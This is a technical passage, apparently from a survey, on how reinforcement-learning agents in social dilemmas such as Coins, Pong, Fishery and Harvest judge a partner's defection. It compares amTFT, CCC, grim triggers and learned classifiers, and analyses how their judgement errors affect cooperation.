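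A false negative, where the judge misses a defection, has the same effect as forgiveness. If the judge misses a share m of defections and the rule forgives a share g of the rest, then g + m(1 − g) of all defections go unpunished. For example, if the judge misses one fifth and the rule forgives one third of the rest, 47% go unpunished. A reader who knows only the designer's figure of one third cannot find the true rate without measuring the judge's error.

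Recent theory of indirect reciprocity uses the same idea. In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have a good reputation for helping others, so the judge's task is to assign reputations. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) adjusts the norm, the benefit and the cost for errors of perception and execution, then applies the same stability conditions. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) considers judges that sometimes mistake a defection for cooperation. Norms that use only helping and refusing to help can be stable when the probability of catching a defection, times the benefit of help, exceeds the cost of helping. The best of these norms then earn as much as they would with a perfect judge. If help is worth three times its cost, the judge needs to catch only a little over a third of defections.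 The model shows how little harm missed defections can do, but it leaves out false positives.

The judge's threshold determines how often it misses defections and how often it mistakes cooperation for defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, missing some defections does less harm than punishing cooperation by mistake, as long as the judge catches enough of them that agents don't gain by defecting.

### Errors that repeat

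All the figures above assume that each reading is independent, but a neural network normally gives the same output for the same input. If it mistakes a particular way of walking past a coin for the start of a theft, it will make that mistake every time the partner walks that way. The consequences worked out here are an inference from the arithmetic above, not a published result.

If a player forgives a third of perceived defections and the judge misclassifies every move its partner makes as a defection, the player cooperates on a third of moves, however long the match lasts. If the partner always cooperates, it earns 1 point a move while the player earns 4.33. If the partner always defects, it earns 2.33. The judge classifies the partner's moves the same way in both cases, so the rule no longer gives the partner any reason to cooperate.

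A test that reports only a judge's average error rate does not show whether the errors are concentrated on a few partners. Suppose an agent meets a hundred partners who always cooperate. If its judge misreads each move with a probability of 1%, every partner gets cooperation on 99.3% of moves. If the judge instead misreads every move by one partner and none by the others, average cooperation is still 99.3%, but that partner gets cooperation on only 33% of moves.

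If misjudgments are independent, punishing only after two perceived defections in a row cuts false positives from 1% of moves to about 0.01%. A partner whose cooperation the judge always misreads as defection still triggers punishment on the second move. Forgiving more often would help this partner, but forgiving more than a third of perceived defections gives every other partner a reason to defect.

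In simple games, tit-for-tat is guaranteed the same average payoff as its partner, but a repeated error also removes this guarantee. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) notes that the payoffs are generally unequal when players misobserve each other. If a strict tit-for-tat player always misreads a steady cooperator's moves as defections, the cooperator earns 0 a move and the tit-for-tat player earns 5.

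The two players' errors may also coincide. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) describes noisy signals with two numbers, the probability that only one particular player misreads and the probability that both do. For independent judges with e = 1%, the second probability is only 0.01%. It could be much higher for two copies of one network given the same screen as input. If every error were shared, two tit-for-tat players would switch between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, spend half their time in each, and average 2 points a move instead of 2.25.

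### Bias in a running total

amTFT punishes when the debit, its running total of the partner's estimated gains, passes the threshold T, so small errors matter through their sum.

When the partner takes exactly the action that the agent's cooperative policy would have taken, the estimated gain is zero by construction. Errors arise only when the partner does something else, which may be just as cooperative, such as taking another route to the same coin. Suppose the partner does so on half the steps and a learned Q function overestimates its gain by 0.02 each time. The debit reaches 1 after 100 steps, even though the partner has never defected. If T is 1, the agent starts punishing the partner almost immediately afterwards.

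Unbiased errors of the same size would mostly cancel. If the estimate were equally likely to be 0.02 too high or too low, the chance of the debit reaching 1 during a 500-step game would be well under 1%. The sum of biased errors grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the sum of unbiased errors typically grows only with the square root of that number. Lerer and Peysakhovich cite accumulating bias as one reason a learned Q function is hard to use here. The bias is a particular risk for a partner with an unfamiliar but honest style, because more of its actions differ from the ones the agent predicts.

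If the judge underestimates a partner's gains, the partner builds up credit, because the published pseudocode doesn't stop the debit from falling below zero. An underestimate of 0.02 on half the steps brings the debit to −1 after 100 steps, so the partner can steal one more coin than usual before the agent responds.

Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that a higher T tolerates more error in the estimates but lets the partner gain more without consequence. Raising the punishment multiplier α deters defection better but makes each false positive more harmful. With the overestimate above, a T of 1, an α of 2 and the punishments of about 16 steps worked out earlier, the agent punishes an honest partner four times in a 500-step game. If both players defect during these punishments, each loses about 2 points per punishment, for a total of about 8 of the 68 points that cooperators earn. With T at 5,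 the agent never punishes the honest partner, but a thief can take about five coins before the first punishment, which loses the agent 10 points.

CCC has a similar weakness. Its low percentile allows for bad luck, but luck averages out, so this allowance shrinks as a share of the total as the game goes on. The leniency setting allows for a steady shortfall. Suppose the simulated cooperators bring the agent 100 points per thousand steps and a defector brings it 40. With a leniency of 0.05, the threshold settles at 97, and CCC eventually classifies an honest but less skilled partner who brings in 96 as a defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem does not cover this partner, because it assumes that a cooperative partner plays a policy that is optimal for the pair.

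### When each agent has its own judge

Economists call it private monitoring when two reciprocating agents each have a judge and neither can see the other's verdicts. An agent that is punished cannot tell whether its partner has turned selfish or is responding to a defection that the partner wrongly perceived.

The amTFT theorem avoids this problem by describing only the best reply of a "fully omniscient" partner, who knows when the agent is cooperating and when it is punishing. A second amTFT agent does not know this. If the first agent starts a mistaken punishment in Coins and takes a coin of the wrong color, the second agent's judge correctly detects a gain, and the second agent may start its own punishment. If that punishment outlasts the first, the first agent returns to cooperation, sees its coins being taken and may punish again. Fixed punishment lengths limit this cycle of retaliation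 only if the two punishments happen to end close together.

*A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 2002) proves that players who sometimes misread each other's moves can come arbitrarily close to full cooperation in equilibrium if they are patient and their readings are accurate enough, even when those readings are private and independent. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) explains that the strategies work because each player acts so that the other's best reply does not depend on what the other believes about the first player's readings.

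In a simplified case, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3, and both players misread 1% of moves. If the agent forgives 66% of the defections it perceives, each cooperation by its partner raises the chance that the agent cooperates next time by about 33 percentage points, which is worth about 1 point to the partner. This offsets the point the partner lost by cooperating, whatever the agent is doing at the moment. The partner therefore earns the same however it plays and doesn't need to guess what the agent has perceived. Two players who both forgive at this rate cooperate on more than 99% of moves.

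The balance depends on the error rate. If the judge misreads 10% of moves instead of 1%, each cooperation brings back only 0.82 points, and defecting scores higher. A designer can write the rule in one line, but has to fit the 66% to a measured error rate. If the rate differs between partners, no single value makes all of them indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

The theorems differ in what they require:

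- Ely and Välimäki need patient players, nearly perfect readings and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Ely and colleagues found that belief-free strategies are generally not enough to reach every reasonable payoff in other games, even as the noise vanishes.
- Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *The Folk Theorem for Games with Private Almost-Perfect Monitoring*, removed the restriction to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their result covers all finite repeated games that meet a standard condition on the range of possible payoffs, with no communication between the players, but it still needs nearly perfect readings.
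- Hitoshi Matsushima's result of 2002, as Ely and colleagues describe it, allows readings that are barely better than chance in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players review many rounds together before responding, so that errors average out. For this, the two players' readings must be independent of each other, given their moves.

Trained judges fit these requirements poorly. All three results assume that, for each pair of moves, the judge gives each reading with a fixed probability. A trained judge's error rate also depends on the board, the partner's style and how much of each the training covered. The judge would need near-perfect accuracy even in states that cooperative training rarely visits, including those that follow a theft or a punishment. Matsushima's averaging resembles amTFT's debit and CCC's running total, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that repeats. Coins and Pong are also single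 games whose state changes from step to step, whereas the theorems are about the same game repeated forever.

### Private judgement in groups

In a group, private errors can spread to agents who made none. The theory of indirect reciprocity at first avoided this by assuming that everyone shares one public reputation for each member. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes a central authority that assigns reputations, which the whole population adopts, so opinions always agree. Under this assumption, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight norms, known as the leading eight, that sustain cooperation.

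Under the Stern Judging norm, people are considered good if they help good people or refuse to help bad ones, and bad if they do the opposite. Suppose Ann misreads Ben and privately considers him bad, while everyone else considers him good. When Cleo helps Ben, everyone else considers her good, but Ann considers her bad. If Ann then refuses to help Cleo, everyone else starts to consider Ann bad. Each later judgement can spread the disagreement further.

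Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested the leading eight without the shared reputation. Most of the eight were no longer stable when there were errors of perception. Even where one of them evolved, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably. Populations with private opinions can also split into subgroups that hardly cooperate with one another. As a partial remedy, *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes rating others on a finer scale than good and bad, which can restore stability. One misreading may then lower someone's score without changing how others treat them. This supports using a graded measure, such as amTFT's debit or the cooperation degree that Wang and colleagues estimate, provided its errors are not all in the same direction.

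Agents could also avoid disagreement by using the same trained judge. Copies of one network that watch the same events reach the same verdicts, which comes close to the public reputation that the leading eight need. But they also share every systematic mistake. If the network always takes an agent for a defector, everyone in the group will treat it as one, whereas an agent misread by one of several separately trained judges may still find others who cooperate with it.

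## Experiments on judging defection by value or by payoff

Experimenters can measure how much the rule that decides when to use an agent's trained policies matters by replacing only that rule. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in Coins and Pong in 2017, comparing amTFT with a grim trigger. In the same year, Peysakhovich and Lerer compared amTFT, which judges a partner by the estimated value of its actions, with CCC, which judges by actual rewards. Later researchers have mostly built new designs instead of repeating these comparisons.

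### amTFT against a grim trigger

Lerer and Peysakhovich ran their training procedure 100 times in Coins and 18 times in Pong. They built several types of agent from the resulting cooperative and punishing policies, and each pairing of types played 1,000 games. The agents did not keep learning during these games, so any difference in score between two types comes from how they choose between the policies.

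The grim trigger compares each of the partner's actions with the one its own cooperative policy would have taken. At the first difference, it switches to the punishing policy for the rest of the game. It needs no Q function or rollouts, and its rule is even easier to state than amTFT's.

| Game | Agent | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Coins | Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
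| Pong | amTFT | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Pong | Grim trigger | −7 | 0 | −18 |

In Coins, two grim triggers earn 2 points each, the same as two defectors. A partner earns 59 points less by cooperating with a grim trigger than by defecting on it, and the difference against a pure defector is 58. The grim trigger therefore defects in practice. This also explains its perfect Safety score, since a defector cannot exploit an agent that is already defecting.

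This happens because two good cooperators rarely play identically. Suppose a player's own coin lies two squares up and one to the right. There are three shortest routes to it, all equally cooperative. If the grim trigger's policy would go up first, the rule counts a partner who goes right first as defecting. Separately trained networks learn different routes in such cases.

If the partner's action differs from the predicted one on only 1% of steps, the grim trigger has a 50% chance of switching to permanent defection by step 69. At 5%, it has the same chance by step 14. The real agents must have switched sooner than that in most games. Two players each gain about 0.66 points for every 1% of a Coins game they spend cooperating, so cooperating for 3% of the game would have doubled the grim trigger's score from 2 to 4.

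When the judge detects defection without error, harsher punishment helps sustain cooperation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows this for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the tournament payoffs. Grim trigger sustains cooperation if players value the next move at least half as much as the current one. Tit-for-tat needs two thirds, because it punishes for only one move. If the next move counts for 60% of the current one, a player facing tit-for-tat earns a discounted total of 7.5 by always cooperating and 7.81 by alternating between defecting and cooperating. Against grim trigger, the same player would get at most 6.5 after defecting, so cooperating is better. In Coins, tit-for-tat does better, and grim trigger produces no cooperation.

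The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the judge, because the grim trigger also differs from amTFT in never forgiving. A rough calculation suggests that both differences matter. Two amTFT agents earn 63 points each, compared with 68 for pure cooperators. If each mistaken punishment lowers the score by about 2 points, as in the example with α = 2, the 5-point shortfall implies two or three mistakes a game. An agent that used amTFT's judge but never forgave would then cooperate for a little over a third of the game on average before its first mistake, and earn about 26 points. On these assumptions, the better judge accounts for about 24 of the 61 points between the grim trigger and amTFT, and forgiveness accounts for the rest.

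Lerer and Peysakhovich's two agents use the same trained policies, yet when each plays Coins against a copy of itself, their scores differ by over 90% of the gap between mutual defection and full cooperation. Someone who inspected only the trained networks could not tell which score to expect.

### A learned Q function against rollouts

Lerer and Peysakhovich also compared amTFT's two ways of estimating a partner's gain, a learned Q function and rollouts. After ordinary training, the Q function gave poor estimates for off-path actions, such as taking a coin of the wrong colour. Judging a theft requires estimating its value when competent cooperation follows. Thefts occur in early training games, when play is poor, but not in late ones, when play is competent, so the network has to extrapolate the value of the combination.

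The network's estimates have to be accurate because the judge subtracts one from another, and the difference is small compared with the estimates. Assuming 500-step games as before and a discount rate of 0.98, a cooperator in Coins can expect about 7 discounted points from the rest of the game, and a theft changes this by about 1. If the estimate for one of the two actions is 10% too high and the other is right, the difference is off by about 0.7 points, which could make a harmless detour look like a theft or hide a real one.

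Lerer and Peysakhovich had to add training for off-path actions to make the Q function usable. Such training helps only if the games include a departure from cooperation followed by cooperative play, since that is the case the Q function has to evaluate. Even after the extra training, amTFT did worse with the learned Q function than with rollouts.

Coins may be an easy case for rollouts. A theft leaves an empty board, and the next coin appears as it would after an honest pickup, so the cooperative policies return to familiar states almost at once and the simulated games after a theft are probably realistic. In a game where a defection changes the board for a long time, rollouts would have to pass through states that the cooperative policies never reached in training, and could lose some of their advantage.

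If an agent compares two actions by simulating 20 games of 50 steps for each, it computes 2,000 steps to judge one move. These numbers are illustrative, but the computation that rollouts require was one reason Peysakhovich and Lerer looked for a way to judge defection without evaluating actions.

### CCC against amTFT in Pong

To compare judging defection by value with judging it by payoff, Peysakhovich and Lerer reused the 18 pairs of Pong agents from the amTFT experiment, so CCC and amTFT chose from the same cooperative and punishing policies. The games had a fixed length. The table also gives the scores from a risky version of Pong, in which losses are rare and large.

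| Agent | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC | SelfMatch, risky | Safety, risky | IncentC, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, a defector earns 12.3 points against a cooperator, who loses 24.3, so the defector scores about twelve goals and concedes almost none. Two defectors lose 5.9 points each, which also works out to about twelve goals, six on each side.

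Two CCC agents score no goals against each other on average, the same as two pure cooperators. Two amTFT agents lose 1.6 points each, or about three goals a game between them, so their judges must sometimes have triggered undeserved punishments. The two designs protect themselves against a defector about equally well. CCC loses 4.6 points more than a defector would in its place, which is a quarter of a pure cooperator's loss, compared with 28% for amTFT. A partner of either agent also does better by cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that CCC performs as well as amTFT in this game, with much less computation.

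They also compared the designs in Coins, on a larger, eight-by-eight board with ten trained copies of each type of agent. CCC did about as well as both amTFT and a method by Jakob Foerster and colleagues in which agents learn to reciprocate without a hand-written rule. CCC's theorem covers only the long run, and its test for defection doesn't use what an action reveals about the future, so it was not obvious that CCC would do as well in a game where every move is visible.

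### The two sets of amTFT scores

The published scores for amTFT in Pong do not match. Lerer and Peysakhovich report a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 2.5 in their main results, but the average scores for each pairing in their appendix give a Safety of about −4 and an IncentC of about 0. Two captions in the appendix chart are also swapped. Peysakhovich and Lerer, using the same 18 trained pairs, report a Safety of −5.2 and an IncentC of 2.6.

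Game length might explain a difference between the two papers, but not one between the main text and appendix of the same paper. The SelfMatch scores of −2 and −1.6 are close, so amTFT's imperfect cooperation with itself in Pong looks like a stable result. A Safety of −4 or −5 seems more credible than −1, since two of the three sources give about that value. Whether an agent gains by cooperating with amTFT in Pong is less certain, because one set of figures shows no gain. In Coins the gain is 33 points, far larger than these discrepancies.

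Eighteen training runs are also few for Pong. They allow at most 153 different pairs of separately trained agents, so 1,000 games must include many repeated pairs. Playing more games reduces the effect of luck within a match but gives no new information about how much training runs differ.

### Rare, large losses

In the risky version of Pong, a player who scores still always gets 1 point, but the other player loses 2/p points with probability p and otherwise loses nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer used p = 0.1, so the opponent loses 20 points on an average of one goal in ten and nothing on the rest. The expected loss per goal is still 2 points, so they kept the policies from ordinary Pong. The games lasted 1,000 steps.

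CCC's Safety fell to −12.2, about half of what a pure cooperator loses. Its IncentC fell from 3.3 to −5.7, meaning a partner does better by defecting on it than by cooperating.

A CCC agent reacts only once its own total has dropped below the threshold, and here most goals do not lower the total. A defector scores about twelve goals per game against a cooperator. The probability that none of them lowers the cooperator's total is 0.9¹², or 28%, so in that share of games a CCC agent could concede goals throughout without its judge registering a loss. Averaged over all games, it would concede about 60% of the twelve goals before starting to punish, which is close to the measured half.

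The same reasoning works less well for ordinary Pong. The agent immediately loses 2 points on the first goal against it, so punishment should start after one of the twelve goals, or 8% of the game, but CCC loses a quarter as much as a cooperator. This may be because the agent cooperates again whenever its total recovers, which gives the opponent another chance to defect.

Large losses also make the threshold a poor guide to when to stop punishing. After losing 20 points, a CCC agent would have to score nearly twenty goals to get back to a threshold near zero. That is more than a defector scores against a cooperator in a whole game, so a single unlucky loss can keep the agent punishing until the end. CCC's high SelfMatch of −0.2 shows that this seldom happened between two CCC agents, because cooperators rarely score on each other.

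amTFT did better in this version because it estimates what an action is worth when the partner takes it. A shot that will probably end in a goal adds to the partner's debit whether or not the goal later turns out to be costly. Its IncentC stayed at 2.5 and its Safety was −3.1. But its SelfMatch fell to −3.6, more than halfway from cooperation to the −5.8 of two defectors. The judge that detects a defector quickly also punishes cooperative partners more often.

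Noisy rollouts are probably part of amTFT's trouble. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that amTFT needs large batches of rollouts in this version. To choose the length of a punishment, the agent has to estimate how much the partner will lose from the goals it concedes. With p = 0.1, the loss from a single goal averages 2 points with a standard deviation of 6, so estimating the average to within about half a point takes roughly 144 simulated goals, while in ordinary Pong one is enough.

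Chance also affects the scores. A pure cooperator's Safety moved from −18.4 to −23.6 between the two versions, although the policies and expected rewards were the same. amTFT's change from −5.2 to −3.1 is smaller and probably due to chance. CCC's fall of 9 points in IncentC is larger, and the delay in detecting goals is a reason to expect it.

The theoretical results on false positives and false negatives apply here. In ordinary Pong, CCC's leniency did it little harm. When defections rarely had consequences, the same rule with the same policies missed so many of them that it no longer deterred defection. The rule "cooperate while your own reward stays above a threshold" depends on how evenly the game spreads its losses, although its wording doesn't show this.

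### Fishery

Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested CCC in Fishery, the game in which neither player can see the other's side of the lake. Each side is a five-by-five grid.

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents on their own rewards and 50 pairs on the sum of both rewards. The selfish agents caught both young and mature fish, while the cooperative agents left the young ones to mature on the other side. They set up 22 matches between CCC agents and partners who always cooperate or always defect. CCC kept cooperating with the cooperators and soon stopped the defectors from exploiting it. In a larger tournament, with policies drawn at random from the 50 runs and games of 1,000 steps, CCC cooperated with itself, was hard to exploit and made cooperation worthwhile for its partner. The paper shows these scores in charts without giving exact figures.

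They also show that the totals of agents with cooperative partners mostly stay above the threshold, while those of agents with defecting partners mostly fall below it after a short time. The test somewhat favours CCC, because the simulated games that set the threshold use policies from the same training procedure as the partners CCC has to classify.

Peysakhovich and Lerer suspect that value-based training failed in Fishery because different situations look the same to the agent. Suppose, for example, that an agent can eat a young fish for 1 point or let it swim across to its partner, who will catch it for 3. In both cases the agent then sees water without a fish, so a network that estimates value only from what the agent sees gives both outcomes the same future value, V. Eating the fish appears to be worth 1 + V and leaving it only V, so the network rates eating 1 point higher, although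 leaving the fish earns the pair 2 points more.

Policy gradient avoided the problem because it credits the partner's 3 points to the action of leaving the fish. Peysakhovich and Lerer did not need to give the network a memory, the usual remedy for hidden information. The best action depends only on the fish that the agent can see, even though the value of its situation depends on fish that it cannot see.

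amTFT judges a partner by the value of its action. In Fishery, a network without memory could not have learned such values reliably, even if it had been able to see the partner. CCC judges the partner by adding up only the agent's own rewards, so this difficulty affects the training of its policies but not its judgement of the partner.

### Later designs

*Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines trained policies with a version of tit-for-tat for more than two agents. A graph records which agents can help which others, and by how much. Suppose Ann can help only Ben, Ben only Cleo, and Cleo only Ann. If Cleo defects, Ann can respond only by withholding help from Ben, who has done nothing wrong. To decide what to do, the top-level rule therefore needs the graph as well as a judge that correctly detects Cleo's defection. The design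 aims to keep the remaining agents cooperating when a cycle of help exists without the defector.

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) uses a running score similar to amTFT's debit, called an influence balance, to record the net effect that two agents have had on each other. The algorithm estimates this effect with a trained network, which it refits on recorded games at regular intervals. When an agent responds to its partner in kind, the balance shrinks, so the agent cannot keep collecting rewards for the same act of reciprocity.

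amTFT uses its debit to switch between two finished policies, whereas this design uses the balance to calculate extra rewards during training. The agent earns more for helping a partner who has helped it and for harming one who has harmed it. Reciprocity then becomes a habit of the trained policy instead of a written instruction that the agent follows during play. A reader can check what the training rewarded but has no short rule from which to predict the agent's next move. Swapping the judge while keeping the policies fixed, as the 2017 experiments did, is also no longer possible, because the policy depends on the judge that trained it.

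### Partners outside the tests

The 2017 tournaments show how much the judge changes an agent's behaviour when its partners are of familiar kinds. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's tournament, the agents had never trained against their opponents, but the opponents had the same type of network and had learned from one of the same two reward schemes. The opponents differed from the agent's own policies about as much as one training run differs from another.

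The three measures also do not cover play against a partner who usually cooperates but occasionally takes a coin, so two agents with equal Safety and IncentC could differ greatly in how much such a partner can take from them.

The tests also do not include an honest partner with an unusual style, such as a person who returns the ball in Pong at a slight angle but within the agent's easy reach. Based on the rules alone, a grim trigger would start punishing at the first such shot, amTFT would add to the debit only if its simulated games ended in more goals for the person, and CCC would respond only after conceding a goal. The amTFT result would depend on how well the trained policy returns angled balls.

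Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that doing well with human partners will take more than theorems and experiments of this kind. They illustrate the difference between judging by payoff and judging by expected value with a game that Fiery Cushman and colleagues introduced in 2009. One player divides money by choosing between a fair die, which usually gives an even split, and an unfair die, which usually gives an uneven one. If the player picks the fair die and the split is uneven, an agent that judges by payoff treats the player as a defector, while an agent that judges by expected value does not.

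The human subjects responded much more to the result of the throw than to the choice of die. People do take intentions into account, but give them less weight than amTFT does. A person playing risky Pong against amTFT might therefore retaliate after an accidental goal that by chance lost them 20 points, and amTFT would add the gains from that retaliation to the person's debit.

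## Experiments on classifiers and learned measures of a partner's intent

An agent can use a trained network to score how cooperative its partner is, instead of adding up rewards or the value of actions as CCC and amTFT do. This removes the need for simulated games during play, but the top-level rule then depends on what the score measures. Experiments show that this is hard to determine, even when the score works well in the games its designers tried.

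### Training a judge on two extremes

Wang and colleagues' agents match their partner's cooperation degree, which a detection network estimates from recent screens. They recorded games in which the partner played either the fully cooperative or the fully defecting policy, labelled each sequence of screens 1 or 0, and trained the network to tell the two apart. For Apple-Pear, where each player prefers a different fruit, they used 10,000 sequences of three to eight screens. For Fruit Gathering, their version of Gathering, they used 4,000 sequences at each of four lengths between 40 and 70 screens, half with each label.

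Wang and colleagues trained the network only on partners at the two extremes, then tested it on partners that blended the two policies, with cooperation degrees from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its average output rose almost linearly with the true degree in both games.

A separate fitted line for each of the agent's own blended policies converts the network's output into a cooperation degree. Separate lines are probably necessary because the screens show both players, so the same partner looks different depending on what the agent is doing. During play, the agent uses the line for the policy closest to its current one. With blends in steps of 0.1, there are eleven lines, none of which appears in the rule "match the partner's degree and add a little". Fitting them requires partners whose true degree the designer already knows.

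### Reading a probability as a degree

A classifier trained this way estimates the probability that a sequence came from the cooperative policy. An output of 0.5 means that the sequence fits both policies equally well, not that the partner cooperates half the time.

A classifier's score can differ widely from a partner's degree of cooperation. Suppose, for example, that a cooperator in Fruit Gathering fires its beam on 2% of steps and a defector on 20%, and that an ideal classifier sees only the number of shots in 50 steps. It gives a 93% probability of cooperation after three shots and 8% after five. A partner halfway between the two policies fires on about 11% of steps. The classifier's average score for this partner over many sequences would be about 0.28, and single scores would mostly be close to 0 or 1.

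So the training does not guarantee a straight line. The near-linear result was measured in two games with one family of partners, and a designer using the method in another game would have to measure it again.

### What the network detects

Wang and colleagues name the frequency of beam firing as the main feature for detecting cooperation in Fruit Gathering. Leibo and colleagues used a hand-written measure of the same quantity to gauge aggressiveness in the original game. If Wang and colleagues' network mostly tracks beam firing, a counter of recent shots might do nearly as well, and anyone could check it. They don't report comparing the two.

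A judge that relies on firing would wrongly give a low score to a player who fires at empty squares and a high score to one who never fires but reaches most of the apples first. The second error could matter, because cooperation in this game mainly affects how the players divide the apples. In *Achieving Cooperation Through Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, a later workshop version by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), one player's reward ranges from about 36 to 118 across all pairs of blended policies, while the pair's total ranges only from 151 to 157.

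In Apple-Pear, the network can wrongly detect cooperation when a selfish player happens to start next to the fruit it prefers. Cooperating there means collecting only one's preferred fruit, and the selfish player also takes that fruit first. Wang and colleagues explain that this moves the player's partner toward cooperation. They offer this as the reason two agents that both began by defecting reached full cooperation within a few episodes. Two defectors also reached full cooperation in Fruit Gathering, but took longer.

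This false negative happens to help, because two defecting agents need some way back to cooperation and a judge that misses some selfishness provides one. The small reciprocation level that the designers added by hand provides another. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, so it is unclear how much of the recovery comes from the written rule.

### Partners who switch

Wang and colleagues also tested their agent against a partner that switched between full cooperation and full defection every 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 100 to 500 steps in Fruit Gathering. The agent earned more than an agent that always cooperated, and the pair earned more together than when the agent always defected. Detection became less accurate when the partner switched often, because the agent had often only just adapted when the partner changed again.

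The hand-set window of 50 screens and the slow smoothing explain part of this delay in Fruit Gathering. Suppose a partner switches from full cooperation to full defection, and the network's estimate falls evenly to zero as the 50 screens fill with the new behaviour. The agent's cooperation degree would then average 63% over the first 100 steps of defection and 15% over the first 500. A partner who knew these settings could gain from short spells of defection.

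### Partners who never appeared

All the partners in these tests used the same two trained policies, blends of them, or the agent's own algorithm. The tests did not include a cooperator from a separate training run, although Lerer and Peysakhovich had already found that separately trained cooperators take different routes to the same coin. The tests also did not include a person or a partner trained to look cooperative while taking more than its share.

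The workshop version claims that the network can assign proper degrees of cooperation even to policies that are not blends of the original two. It argues that firing frequency varies with the degree of cooperation and that the network learns such patterns, but it reports no test of the claim. The argument is plausible for partners who defect by firing more often, though not for those who defect in some other way.

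Readers can check this design's blending formula, smoothing and matching rule, and can see how the network scores blends of known policies. They have no reference value for checking its score of a new kind of partner.

### Rewarding an agent for matching its partner

Eccles and colleagues also have agents match how cooperatively their partner behaves, but they put the rule into the training reward. Their experiments use two kinds of agent. An innovator learns only from its own reward, and an imitator gets an extra reward for being as kind as the innovator:

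extra reward = −(N(imitator) − N(innovator))²

N is a running score of how kind an agent's recent actions were, with older actions counting for less. The extra reward is zero when the two agents' scores are equal and negative otherwise. Eccles and colleagues tuned the weight of this reward relative to the game's own reward separately for each game.

Suppose the innovator in Coins has just taken two of the imitator's coins, each counting as −1, and the imitator has taken none. The imitator's extra reward is then −4. If the imitator takes one coin back, the reward rises to −1, and if it takes two, the reward rises to 0. An imitator that is kinder than its partner by two coins therefore loses as much as one that is meaner by two. The reward allows forgiveness only because old actions lose weight over time. If each action lost 2% of its weight per step, a theft would count half as much after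 about 34 steps.

As with the influence balance, the formula only shapes the trained policy, so a reader has to observe the agent to see how well it learned to match.

### Kindness measured by hand and by network

Eccles and colleagues used the same matching reward with two measures of kindness. One is a formula written by hand for each game, and the other is a "niceness network" that learns which actions help or harm the imitator. Only the measure differs, so the comparison shows how much performance drops when it is learned instead of written by hand.

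The experiments used three games, Coins, Cleanup and Harvest. Coins has one innovator and one imitator, and the other two have one innovator and four imitators. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone stops collecting them to clear waste from a river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the players strip bare never regrows.

| Game | Hand-written score | Result with the hand-written score | Result with the niceness network |
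|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | −1 for taking the partner's coin | Higher total reward than selfish learners, and more coins go to their owners | Also better than selfish learners on both counts |
| Cleanup | 1 for each action that removes waste | Much higher total reward and more cleaning than among selfish learners | Close to the hand-written score |
| Harvest | Number of apples near the one eaten, up to 3 | Higher reward and more sustainable harvesting than among selfish learners | Better than selfish learners, but slower to improve and less sustainable than with the hand-written score |

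In Cleanup, the innovator periodically cleared the river and several imitators followed, so all five agents had apples to collect. When Eccles and colleagues removed the imitators and let copies of the trained innovator continue learning together, cleaning and rewards fell quickly. The innovator had apparently cleaned because the others responded to it.

The gap between the two scores is larger in Harvest. Eccles and colleagues measured sustainability by the average point in the episode at which agents ate apples, where even harvesting gives 0.5. Selfish learners reached only 0.1. With either score, the agents first depleted the apples as they got better at collecting them, and later recovered. Recovery was faster with the hand-written score, which Eccles and colleagues attribute to an easier learning problem, since the imitators did not have to discover what counts as kind.

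A hand-written score can also be wrong, but a reader can find the error. In Harvest, an agent that eats nothing scores 0, the lowest possible score, and so does an agent that eats only isolated apples, although the first behaviour is the least harmful and the second is the most harmful. This probably had little effect on the experiments, where all agents had a reason to eat. Eccles and colleagues note that Harvest has no clear measure of kindness.

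### What the niceness network measures

The niceness network estimates the imitator's future reward in two ways, once from the innovator's situation alone and once from its situation and its action together. The niceness of an action is the difference:

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the imitator's expected future reward when the innovator is in state s, and Q(s, a) is the imitator's expected future reward after the innovator takes action a in that state. The method needs the innovator's states and actions but, unlike amTFT, does not need the innovator's rewards for training.

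An action's score depends on the partner's habits. Suppose an innovator stands next to the imitator's coin, and the imitator loses 2 points if the innovator takes it. If the innovator takes such coins 10% of the time, the expected loss is 0.2 points, so taking the coin scores −1.8 and walking past scores 0.2. If it takes them 90% of the time, taking the coin scores −0.2 and walking past scores 1.8. The two actions differ by 2 points in both cases, so matching can still work if both agents are in similar positions, but the score of a single theft doesn't measure how much harm it did.

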